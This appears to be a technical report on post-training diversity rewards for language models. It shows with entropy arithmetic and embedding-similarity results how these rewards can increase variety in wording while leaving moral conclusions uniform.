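# When Diversity Rewards Produce New Wording but the Same Moral Conclusions

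## What is a diversity reward, and what counts as a stance?

A diversity reward is any part of a language model's training objective that gives higher scores to answers that differ from one another. Developers add one because the training that makes a model helpful also tends to make its answers alike. Pressing the regenerate button ten times produces ten different texts, but *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that these often amount to one idea in ten phrasings. This sameness is easy to overlook on a moral question, because the answers can differ in vocabulary, tone and supposed speaker while all giving the same advice. A reward based on differences in the text will still reward those answers.

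### Post-training and the quality reward

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of good answers, which the model learns to reproduce, and continues with a stage driven by preferences or rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this later stage in terms of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the model, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's successive tokens.

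The quality reward is a score for how good or correct a finished answer is. Developers can get this score from a separate reward model, trained on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Where a correct answer exists, as in mathematics, they can use a simple rule to check for it. They can also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers directly. For moral dilemmas, *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small judge to check each answer against criteria that people had written for that dilemma, such as whether the answer weighs the interests of those affected.

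A widely used method for turning such scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy produces a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. The group also makes it convenient for developers to add a diversity reward, since each answer already has others to be compared with.

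Without such an addition, a policy that puts all its probability on one top-scoring answer is optimal even when other answers score equally well, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. Developers commonly soften this effect by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Small differences in reward can still produce large differences in probability. If the original model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 10$, and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 50$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the risk that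 a slight majority among the people who ranked the training answers can become a strong preference in the model in this way.

### How much the answers narrow

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every training stage. The 15 tasks ranged from code and mathematics to stories and contested questions, and each prompt was answered 16 times. To measure variety of meaning, the paper uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way and equals 1 when their directions match. The distance between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the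 version that reasons before it answers and 0.11 in the version that answers directly.

Variety of wording did not fall with it, as a measure of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score on this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Variety in wording and variety in meaning can thus move in opposite directions even without a diversity reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found a similar pattern on everyday open-ended prompts. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a quality reward alone cut its number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences barely moved, from 93.9% to 92.8%. *BODHI* (2026) compared four models trained by reinforcement learning on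 checkable rewards with counterparts trained by imitation, and in three of the four, more variety was lost in meaning than in syntax.

Some of this narrowing comes from removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, against 83% on a test of following instructions. Answers to value-laden questions cannot be filtered for correctness in this way. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the reasoning model lost 78% of its embedding diversity, yet a classifier still detected many contradictions between its answers. The researchers could not tell whether these reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence. They also warn that measuring how varied a set of texts is does not show which perspectives are missing, so the 78% is not the share of opinions lost.

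Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring opinions by first choosing an attribute and then measuring its spread. They define generative monoculture as a narrower spread of that attribute in the model's output than in the human source material. One attribute was whether a book review is positive or negative. For each of 742 books, they compared ten human reviews with up to ten from a model. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from 0 to 1 across books, while Llama-2-chat's reviews averaged above 0.85 for most books. A verdict on a book is a kind of conclusion, so this is better evidence about stances than any distance between embeddings.

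Dierking and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train three models towards one side of each of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, and the shift carried over to their free-form answers. The experiment shows how easily a one-sided signal spreads, but real post-training mixes many objectives, so it remains unclear how one-sided any deployed assistant is.

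### Why and how developers pay for difference

Part of the motive for diversity rewards is practical. Voting among 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of the Olmo base model by 24%, but that of the reasoning model by only 0.4%, because its answers were nearly identical and mostly right already. Models also write training data for other models, and their answers can be repetitive. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time when asked for a random person. Wu and colleagues worry that students who research an essay with a chatbot may never see the less favoured opinion.

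However, the value of variety depends on the task, as Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*. In Dhingra's example, answers about severe chronic pain should agree on safe dosages but differ in the treatments they suggest. Dhingra also distinguishes variety across answers from several views within one answer, which current models tend to favour. This distinction matters for moral questions because a model may list the case for each side every time but always recommend the same thing, as Zhang and colleagues observed in models they had trained.

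The methods fall into a handful of families:

- An entropy bonus, which *PAEC* (2026) describes, pays the policy for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens; *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that it brings little gain in language-model training.
- Selection of diverse preference pairs, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers over the most ordinary of the poor ones.
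- Distribution matching, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply to mathematics and code, trains the policy to give answers in proportion to a function of their reward, so that several good answers can survive together.
- Embedding distance is the basis of the method that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, propose, which pays a group of answers for how widely their embeddings spread.
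- Grouping by a classifier or an LLM judge sorts answers by whether they count as the same and pays more for those with few equivalents; Li and colleagues use a classifier that learned from human labels.

Distribution matching has no separate reward term for diversity, but it belongs here because its objective favours a spread of answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes another route, conditioning a model's answers on explicit mode tokens. For this report, the important difference between the families is how they determine which differences count. An entropy bonus or embedding distance responds to any variation in the text, while a classifier or judge applies a criterion that a developer could in principle write in terms of the answer's conclusion.

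### Five layers of difference

Zhang and colleagues use a dilemma that works well as a running example. A brand sends a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers significant career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Should the blogger praise it, or tell readers about its flaws and risk the relationship with the brand?

Two answers to this question can differ in wording, framing, persona, reasons or stance. The answers below are invented. Each one after the first mainly changes the layer named beside it.

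| Layer changed | Answer | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | "Publish an honest review. Your readers trust you, and praise for this dress would cheat them." | Honest review |
| Wording | "Tell people what the dress is really like. They rely on your word, and a glowing post would deceive them." | Honest review |
| Framing | "Picture a reader who saves for a month to buy this dress because you praised it. She trusted you, and you cheated her. Publish an honest review." | Honest review |
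| Persona | "I edited fashion pages for thirty years, and I tell every newcomer the same. Readers trust you, so don't cheat them. Publish an honest review." | Honest review |
| Reasons | "Publish an honest review. Hidden paid praise may break advertising rules, and you would be the one to pay the fine." | Honest review |
| Stance | "Publish the positive review. Readers know that bloggers work with brands, so the praise would cheat nobody." | Positive review |

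A stance is the conclusion or moral position that an answer takes on a question. Differences in wording, framing, persona, order or format that leave the stance unchanged are surface variation. Reasons are harder to classify. Someone who advises honesty out of respect for readers and someone who advises it for fear of a fine disagree about something, and might well give different advice on another dilemma, but they give this blogger the same advice. In an example from Li and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone diversity training had to name one shop for a leather wallet, and two of its four answers named Bellroy with different explanations. Li and colleagues regard those two answers as meaningfully distinct, while someone counting conclusions would regard them as a repeat.

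Training can also change the layers separately. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a version of its model whose diversity reward measured only embedding distance. That version reached the greatest embedding distance of all those compared, but its scores for variety of tone and style fell substantially.

Before counting stances, a researcher has to decide how finely to divide them, because a finer division yields more apparent disagreement from the same answers. The blogger could publish an honest review, publish a positive one, or return the dress and publish nothing. Writing to the brand privately before posting an honest review might be a fourth stance or just a polite version of the first. Dierking and colleagues use two opposing poles per question, which keeps the measurement clean but leaves no room for a third option.

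### When the score rises and the stances do not

Stance diversity is how evenly a model's answers to one question spread over the different stances. One way to compute it is entropy, which Wu and colleagues use for attributes that come in categories. If $p_s$ is the share of answers that take stance $s$, then

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

Suppose that before training, five of eight answers advise the blogger to be honest, two advise praise, and one advises silence. The entropy of the stances is about 1.30 bits, and the maximum for three stances is 1.58. After training, all eight answers advise honesty, but one is written in the voice of an editor, another as a letter to a younger self, and a third as a list of legal risks. The entropy is now zero, though a diversity score based on words or embeddings may well have gone up.

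In this failure, the diversity score stays high or rises while stance diversity stays low or falls. Low stance diversity need not be a fault in the answers. If almost every careful person would tell the blogger to be honest, a model that always does so may be giving good advice. The mistake is to treat the diversity score as evidence that the model offers a range of moral positions.

Such a failure can happen in two ways, which call for different repairs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a way to tell them apart. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal under some base policy. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and serves the true goal worse than the base policy did. The definition deliberately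 excludes a score that never correlated with the goal.

For diversity rewards, the test starts before training. A researcher samples groups of answers to many dilemmas and checks whether the groups with higher diversity scores also contain more stances. If they do, and the correlation then breaks during training, the policy has learned to exploit the score. If there was no correlation to begin with, the score never measured stance, and the policy has only done what the score rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that keeping a policy close to its starting point can protect the true goal against hacking, but their guarantee depends on the initial correlation. When that correlation is absent, the guarantee doesn't apply and the score needs to be replaced.

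Both problems occur in mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the variety of approaches among correct solutions. Correct solutions to one problem share their conclusion, so an approach corresponds to the reasons in an answer to the blogger, not to its stance. Without any training, light rewording made two solutions with the same approach score as further apart than two with different approaches, both by word overlap and by embedding distance. Lee and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward from an LLM judge that grouped solutions by approach. The variety of approaches fell during training, by 18% as measured by that judge and by 38% as measured by a judge not used in training.

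A score can also be partly blind. The standard scores that Lee and colleagues examined could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three. A score might likewise detect when a model's answers to the blogger go from unanimous to split, but fail to detect a third position.

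## How can a model earn a diversity reward without changing its conclusions?

A question like the blogger's has two or three possible stances, but a writer can defend each one in almost unlimited ways. If a reward counts every difference between answers, most of the differences it counts will therefore leave the stance unchanged. The entropy formula for stance diversity also applies to whole answers, and comparing the two entropies shows the size of the imbalance.

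### Splitting the entropy of answers

Let $Y$ be a complete answer and $S$ its stance. If each answer takes exactly one stance, then knowing $Y$ settles $S$, and the chain rule of entropy gives

$$H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y \mid S)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the stances. $H(Y \mid S)$ is the average entropy of the answers within a stance, and it covers everything that can vary while the advice stays fixed, including wording, framing, persona and reasons. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) derives the same split for correct solutions to mathematics problems, with solution strategies in place of stances. If the classifier that assigns stances may give the same text different labels, the average entropy of the labels given the text, $H(S \mid Y)$, must be subtracted from the right-hand side.

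With $k$ stances, $H(S)$ cannot exceed $\log_2 k$, which is 1 bit for two stances. The entropy within a stance has no such limit, because it grows with the length of the answer. If each token carries half a bit of uncertainty on average, a 200-token answer has 100 bits of entropy, and at most 1 of those bits comes from the choice between two stances. A policy that stops producing one of the stances therefore loses at most 1 bit, which two more tokens of ordinary text would offset.

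Similarly, Yu and colleagues note that in mathematics, total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, uses fewer phrasings or knows fewer strategies. They add that training software usually logs the average entropy per token, not the entropy of whole answers. In their experiments with two Qwen2.5 models, this average was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones for all 12 trained models, so part of the apparent variety was uncertainty in solutions that turned out wrong. They did not estimate the entropy within a strategy, so their runs do not show how large the two terms are in practice.

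Entropy and variety of wording seem to move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results from training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with entropy bonuses of different strengths. The share of distinct word sequences in the model's answers closely followed its entropy during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, so the experiment could not show any effect on stances.

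### Why a small reward gap removes a stance

An entropy bonus asks the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \frac{1}{\beta} H(\pi)$$

where $r(y)$ is the quality reward of answer $y$ and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller bonus. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(y)$ to be the same for every answer, and so

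$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(\beta r(y))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Distribution matching starts from the other end. FlowRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, takes this same $p(y)$ as its target and minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Written out, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = -H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z$$

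Since $\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, minimising this expression is the same as maximising the reward plus the entropy bonus. The two families train differently but have the same optimum. This equivalence holds when the bonus is on the entropy of whole answers, and a bonus on average token entropy only approximates the whole-answer bonus.

FlowRL took its training technique from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step and to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) had already used GFlowNets to train a language model to sample from a chosen target distribution over text continuations and chains of reasoning. The goal was better inference, and varied samples helped when the answers from several chains were combined. Neither FlowRL nor the earlier method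 requires the target distribution to include a variable for the conclusion.

A stance's share is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that take it. If stance $s$ has $n_s$ possible wordings and each of them earns the reward $r_s$, then

$$P(s) \propto n_s \exp(\beta r_s)$$

Suppose that honest reviews and positive reviews each have 1,000 wordings, that honest ones score 0.1 higher, and that $\beta = 50$. The odds are again about 148 to 1, so 0.67% of the answers are positive reviews. The entropy of the stances falls from 1 bit to 0.06. The entropy within each stance stays at $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, because all the wordings of a stance remain equally likely. Total entropy is therefore 10.02 bits, which is still 91% of the 10.97-bit maximum. If each review had 200 tokens, with two equally good choices at each, total entropy would be 99.5% of its maximum.

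The size of the bonus explains why the policy settles there. At $\beta = 50$, one bit of entropy adds about 0.014 to the reward. Splitting the answers evenly between the two stances would earn that amount once but lower average quality by 0.05. Choosing between two synonyms with equal probability earns the same 0.014 without lowering quality.

The number of wordings also matters. Positive reviews in this example would need 148 times as many wordings, or about 7.2 more bits of entropy, to become equally likely. At half a bit per token, that takes about 15 extra tokens. An entropy bonus can thus shift probability towards a stance merely because responses defending it are longer.

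A gap of 0.1 can easily arise on a moral question. The judge that Zhang and colleagues trained marks each criterion $i$ as met ($j_i = 1$) or not ($j_i = 0$). Each criterion has a weight $w_i$, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i| j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|}$$

If answers that advise honesty usually meet a criterion carrying a tenth of the positive weight, and answers that advise praise usually miss it, the answers advising honesty will typically score 0.1 higher. This can happen even if nobody meant to favor either stance.

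Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15. Under the simple formula, a reward gap of 0.1 would then give odds of only 4.5 to 1. But their working version also rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, which can turn small differences into large ones. It also divides log-probabilities by the length of the answer to keep training stable. If that loss reached zero for answers of equal length $L$, the odds between two of them would shift by a factor of $\exp(L\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the rescaled gap. This is far steeper than the simple formula, though a finite training run may not reach zero loss. In mathematics, all correct solutions earn the same reward, so the steepness mainly makes correct answers more likely than wrong ones, but with graded scores for moral answers it would also make some stances more likely than others.

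### What a penalty for leaving the base model preserves

The usual penalty for drifting from the base model is a KL divergence. Its optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by the same argument as above, is the base model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(\beta r(y))$$

The two objectives are close relatives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

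$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers to which the base model assigns high probability. A stance's starting share now depends on how much probability the base model gives it, rather than on how many ways it can be worded.

The penalty preserves some of those habits better than others. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the optimum keeps the base model's distribution among answers with equal rewards, since moving probability between them cannot raise the reward. If all honest reviews score the same, their mix of phrasings does not change. The penalty protects the balance between stances much less. Dierking and colleagues show that if every answer with one stance scores at least $\Delta$ above every answer with the other, the base model's odds in favour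 of the higher-scoring stance grow by a factor of at least $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. In the running example, a base model that favours honesty by 4 to 1 would end at about 594 to 1. If the gap favoured praise, the same model would end at 37 to 1 for praise.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the base model could give keeps some probability. A user may still never see some of those answers. For example, a stance with a 0.67% share has only a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers.

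Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, state the limit of a fixed penalty as a theorem about solution strategies in reinforcement learning. For any share above zero, however small, there is a finite ratio of reward gap to penalty strength beyond which all the other strategies together get less than that share. For two stances that start level, the favoured one reaches 99% when this ratio, $\beta\Delta$, is about 4.6. Common settings can go well past this point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training with a weak penalty narrows the output because narrow output is optimal under the objective, so a better optimiser would not help. Their example of a weak penalty is a coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to $\beta = 1000$. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 gives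 the favoured stance odds of about 22,000 to 1.

### What the other formulas count

DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, pairs the most unusual good answer with the most ordinary poor one for contrast. An answer counts as good if its score is within a set percentage of the score range from the top, and as poor if it is within the same percentage from the bottom.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to decide what is unusual, on invented characters and creative writing: low probability under the model, rare words, and an LLM judge's opinion. Counting rare words can detect a stance only through its vocabulary. Low probability responds only weakly to a rare stance. A stance that the policy takes one time in ten makes the whole answer less likely by 3.3 bits, while an odd voice that makes each of 200 tokens less likely by a tenth of a bit adds 20 bits. The method would then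 choose honest advice in the odd voice over the rare advice in a plain one. The quality threshold can also exclude a stance. If scores run from 0.5 to 0.9 and the threshold admits only the top 25% of that range, answers must score at least 0.8, so positive reviews that score 0.75 are never chosen.

DQO, which Chen and colleagues propose, scores the whole group. It builds a table $L$ of the similarities between the embeddings of the $k$ answers and adds the logarithm of the table's determinant to the reward:

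$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det L$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity, and the remaining term is a KL penalty. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span. For two answers with cosine similarity $c$, it equals $1 - c^2$, which is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. Because its logarithm falls sharply when two answers have nearly identical embeddings, Chen and colleagues train with $\log\det(L + I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This quantity lies between 0 and $k$. Each answer then gets credit for what it adds to the score of the others.

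Chen and colleagues prefer the determinant to average distance because two tight clusters far apart can have a large average distance. But the determinant can reward differences in style more than differences in stance. Take four answers and suppose that any two embeddings either coincide or are perpendicular. Four identical answers score $\log 5 = 1.61$. Two identical honest reviews and two identical positive ones score $\log 9 = 2.20$. Four answers in four unrelated styles score $\log 16 = 2.77$, even if all of them advise honesty. When a group contains more answers than the question has stances, the model can get the rest of the score only by varying answers within a stance. Real embeddings don't fit this simple pattern, and how close they place opposed moral texts has to be measured.

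Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, offer two measures for mathematics in a method called DIVER. The textual measure averages $1 - \text{BLEU}$ over the other answers in the group, where BLEU is a score for overlapping word sequences. The equational measure is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. The combined reward is

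$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda\, d_i \quad \text{if the answer is correct}, \qquad r'_i = r_i \quad \text{otherwise}$$

where $d_i$ is the diversity measure, cut off at an upper limit, and the weight $\lambda$ shrinks during training. The condition stops a wrong answer from earning anything for being different, but a moral dilemma has no answer key to supply it.

Word overlap can also rate opposite moral answers as more alike than answers that agree. "You should publish the positive review" and "You should not publish the positive review" share most of their word pairs, while "Publish an honest review" and "Tell readers what the dress is really like" share none. The equational measure gives a score of zero to any text without formulas, which includes almost every moral answer.

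Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem that their bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. Yet in their derivation, the bonus over a complete answer adds up to that answer's diversity score, apart from a discount factor. Two correct answers of equal length with different scores therefore earn different totals, so the bonus favors the more unusual one.

Li and colleagues' method, Darling, comes closest to counting conclusions. A classifier judges whether each pair of answers means the same thing, and an answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In an example with four jokes about programming, two use the double meaning of "bug". Each of those differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. Darling multiplies the diversity score by the quality reward because Li and colleagues found that the two are hard to balance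 in a sum when their scales differ.

The rewards then depend on which answers the classifier treats as the same. Suppose seven answers advise the blogger to be honest and one advises praise, with quality rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. If the classifier groups answers by their advice, each honest answer differs from only one of the seven others, so its reward drops to 0.13, while the answer advising praise keeps 0.80. If the classifier treats different reasons as different meanings, and the seven honest answers give seven different reasons, all eight answers have a diversity of 1. The rewards return to 0.9 and 0.8, so the diversity reward gives the minority stance no advantage. Li and colleagues regarded the two wallet recommendations as distinct, which shows that this second reading is a natural one.

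The effect of two recent remedies depends on whether they count stances or wordings. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives, so that the target makes all good answers equally likely. A stance with more good wordings therefore gets a larger share. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which makes the ideal share of an outcome proportional to its reward. If the outcome is the stance, rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 give ideal shares of 53% and 47%. But if the outcome is the exact text, every long answer is unique, so every reward grows by the same factor and GRPO's comparison with the group average cancels the correction.

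### Several rounds of self-training

The loss can build up when developers repeatedly train a model on its own selected answers. Suppose that a quarter of the answers take a minority stance at first, that the odds of that stance halve in each round, and that each stance always has 1,024 equally likely wordings, or 10 bits. The table shows arithmetic from these assumptions, not data from any model.

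| Round | Minority share | Stance entropy (bits) | Total entropy (bits) | Chance of seeing the minority stance in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.81 | 10.81 | 99% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.59 | 10.59 | 92% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.39 | 10.39 | 72% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.24 | 10.24 | 48% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.14 | 10.14 | 28% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 10.08 | 15% |

After five rounds, stance entropy has fallen by 90% and total entropy by less than 7%. Someone who tracked only total entropy might conclude that training had preserved the model's variety.

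If each round penalises distance from the previous round's model, the odds change by a factor of $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$ per round, so at $\beta = 50$ a gap $\Delta$ of only 0.014 halves them. Moving the reference point each round also makes the penalties much weaker than they look, since five such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with $\beta$ five times as large.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) provides theory for such loops. Its main example is image generators. Users pick a favourite among several versions and put it online, where it can enter the next model's training data. If people select according to a reward, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward, even though the model has no direct access to it. Earlier theoretical work on retraining without such selection found either collapse or stability, depending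 on the share of model-generated data. A developer who keeps adding human writing may therefore see a slower decline than the table shows, or none.

### When the mechanism fails to operate

If answers are one token long, such as "A" or "B", they can vary in almost nothing but stance, so total entropy equals stance entropy. A reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 50$ still produces odds of 148 to 1, but the entropy falls to 6% of its maximum, and anyone who monitors it will notice. The bonus can also reward only variation in stance. An entropy bonus that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore not work on essays about the same dilemmas.

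When both stances earn the same reward, the factor $\exp(\beta\Delta)$ equals 1, but this doesn't make their shares equal. Under an entropy bonus, the stance with more possible wordings gets a larger share, while under a KL penalty the shares stay the same as in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, when rewards are equal, weakening the penalty doesn't make an answer that the base model rarely gives any more likely.

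Equal rewards at the optimum also do not guarantee that the balance between stances stays steady during training. Sinha and colleagues study plain reward maximisation in an idealised setting and find that the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. Suppose that 60% of answers advise honesty and 30% advise praise, all with a reward of 1, while the other 10% are useless and earn 0. Both stances have an advantage of 0.1, but the log-odds of honesty over praise rise at a rate of 0.06 - 0.03 = 0.03 because honesty is more common. Sinha and colleagues call eventual collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards, but their equation supports a narrower claim. The drift slows as the useless answers disappear, and it stops if all answers earn the same reward, because both advantages are then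 zero.

The worked example also assumed that all wordings of a stance score the same, but real judges prefer some styles to others. If the scores within a stance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, then at $\beta = 50$ the entropy within that stance falls by about 0.7 bits out of 10. A wider spread lowers the entropy further, and wording can then narrow along with the stances. A high diversity score is therefore most likely to accompany a single conclusion when the quality reward depends on what an answer recommends and hardly at all on how it is worded.

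## Why can embedding scores mistake rewording for disagreement?

A diversity reward based on embeddings gives a policy a higher score when the embeddings of its answers lie far apart. It can track stance only if answers with opposite conclusions usually lie further apart than answers that agree. Developers mostly train embedding models to place texts on the same topic close together, and rarely to separate them by stance. All answers to the blogger's question share a topic.

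### How training puts topic first

Search engines are the main use for text embeddings. The model embeds a query and each document separately, and the engine returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the query. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, describe the standard way to train such a model, called contrastive learning. Each training batch contains a query, a passage that matches it and many passages that do not. Training raises the query's similarity to the match and lowers its similarity to the rest. A common form of the loss is

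$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\kappa c_+)}{\exp(\kappa c_+) + \sum_j \exp(\kappa c_j)}$$

where $c_+$ is the similarity between the query and the match, $c_j$ is its similarity to non-matching passage $j$, and $\kappa$ is a fixed scale.

This loss often teaches a model little about stance, as an invented example shows. Suppose a query asks for reasons why bloggers should disclose payments. The matching passage has a similarity of 0.80, fifteen passages about football, tax and cookery have 0.20 each, and $\kappa$ is 20. The loss is then about 0.0001, so training on this batch barely changes the model, even though recognising the topic was enough to reach that loss. If a passage arguing against disclosure, with a similarity of 0.78, replaces one of the fifteen, the loss rises to 0.51. Training pushes the two sides apart only in this second case. Developers do add non-matching passages on the query's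 topic, known as hard negatives, but these need not take the opposite side.

The usual tests of embedding models also favour topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points to the scale on which people rate the similarity of two sentences for a standard benchmark. The scale has no separate score for contradiction. Rescaled from 0 to 1, it gives 0 to sentences on different topics, 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic, and 0.6 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

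### Negation moves an embedding very little

Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated on this scale and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then tested whether the original sentence was closer to its partner or to its own negation. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases, averaged over the embedding models. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77% of cases. The models therefore usually place very close paraphrases nearer than contradictions, but they place loose paraphrases and contradictions about equally near. A diversity reward based on embedding distance can thus encourage a policy to reword its answers loosely.

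In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, Introne (2023) found that a popular general-purpose embedding model gave "climate change is real" and its negation a similarity of 0.9. All the models Introne tried did poorly at telling such opposed statements apart. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rewording a sentence and negating it. They used SONAR, a sentence embedding model, to embed a long sentence saying that funding for some grants may be available. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave a higher similarity of 0.98.

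Chen and colleagues' reward uses a determinant, which is $1 - c^2$ for two answers with similarity $c$. It is 0.078 for the reworded pair and 0.040 for the negated pair, so the harmless rewording scores about twice as high as the negation. The table also shows results for four embedding models on one of Cao's examples, a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. People rated the paraphrase of this headline 0.96 out of 1.

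| Embedding model | Similarity, reworded | Similarity, negated | Determinant, reworded | Determinant, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.328 | 0.116 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.208 | 0.116 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.135 | 0.078 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| SONAR (grant sentence) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.078 | 0.040 |

Cao tried nine models on the headline. Eight put the negation closer than the paraphrase, and multilingual-e5 gave a tie.

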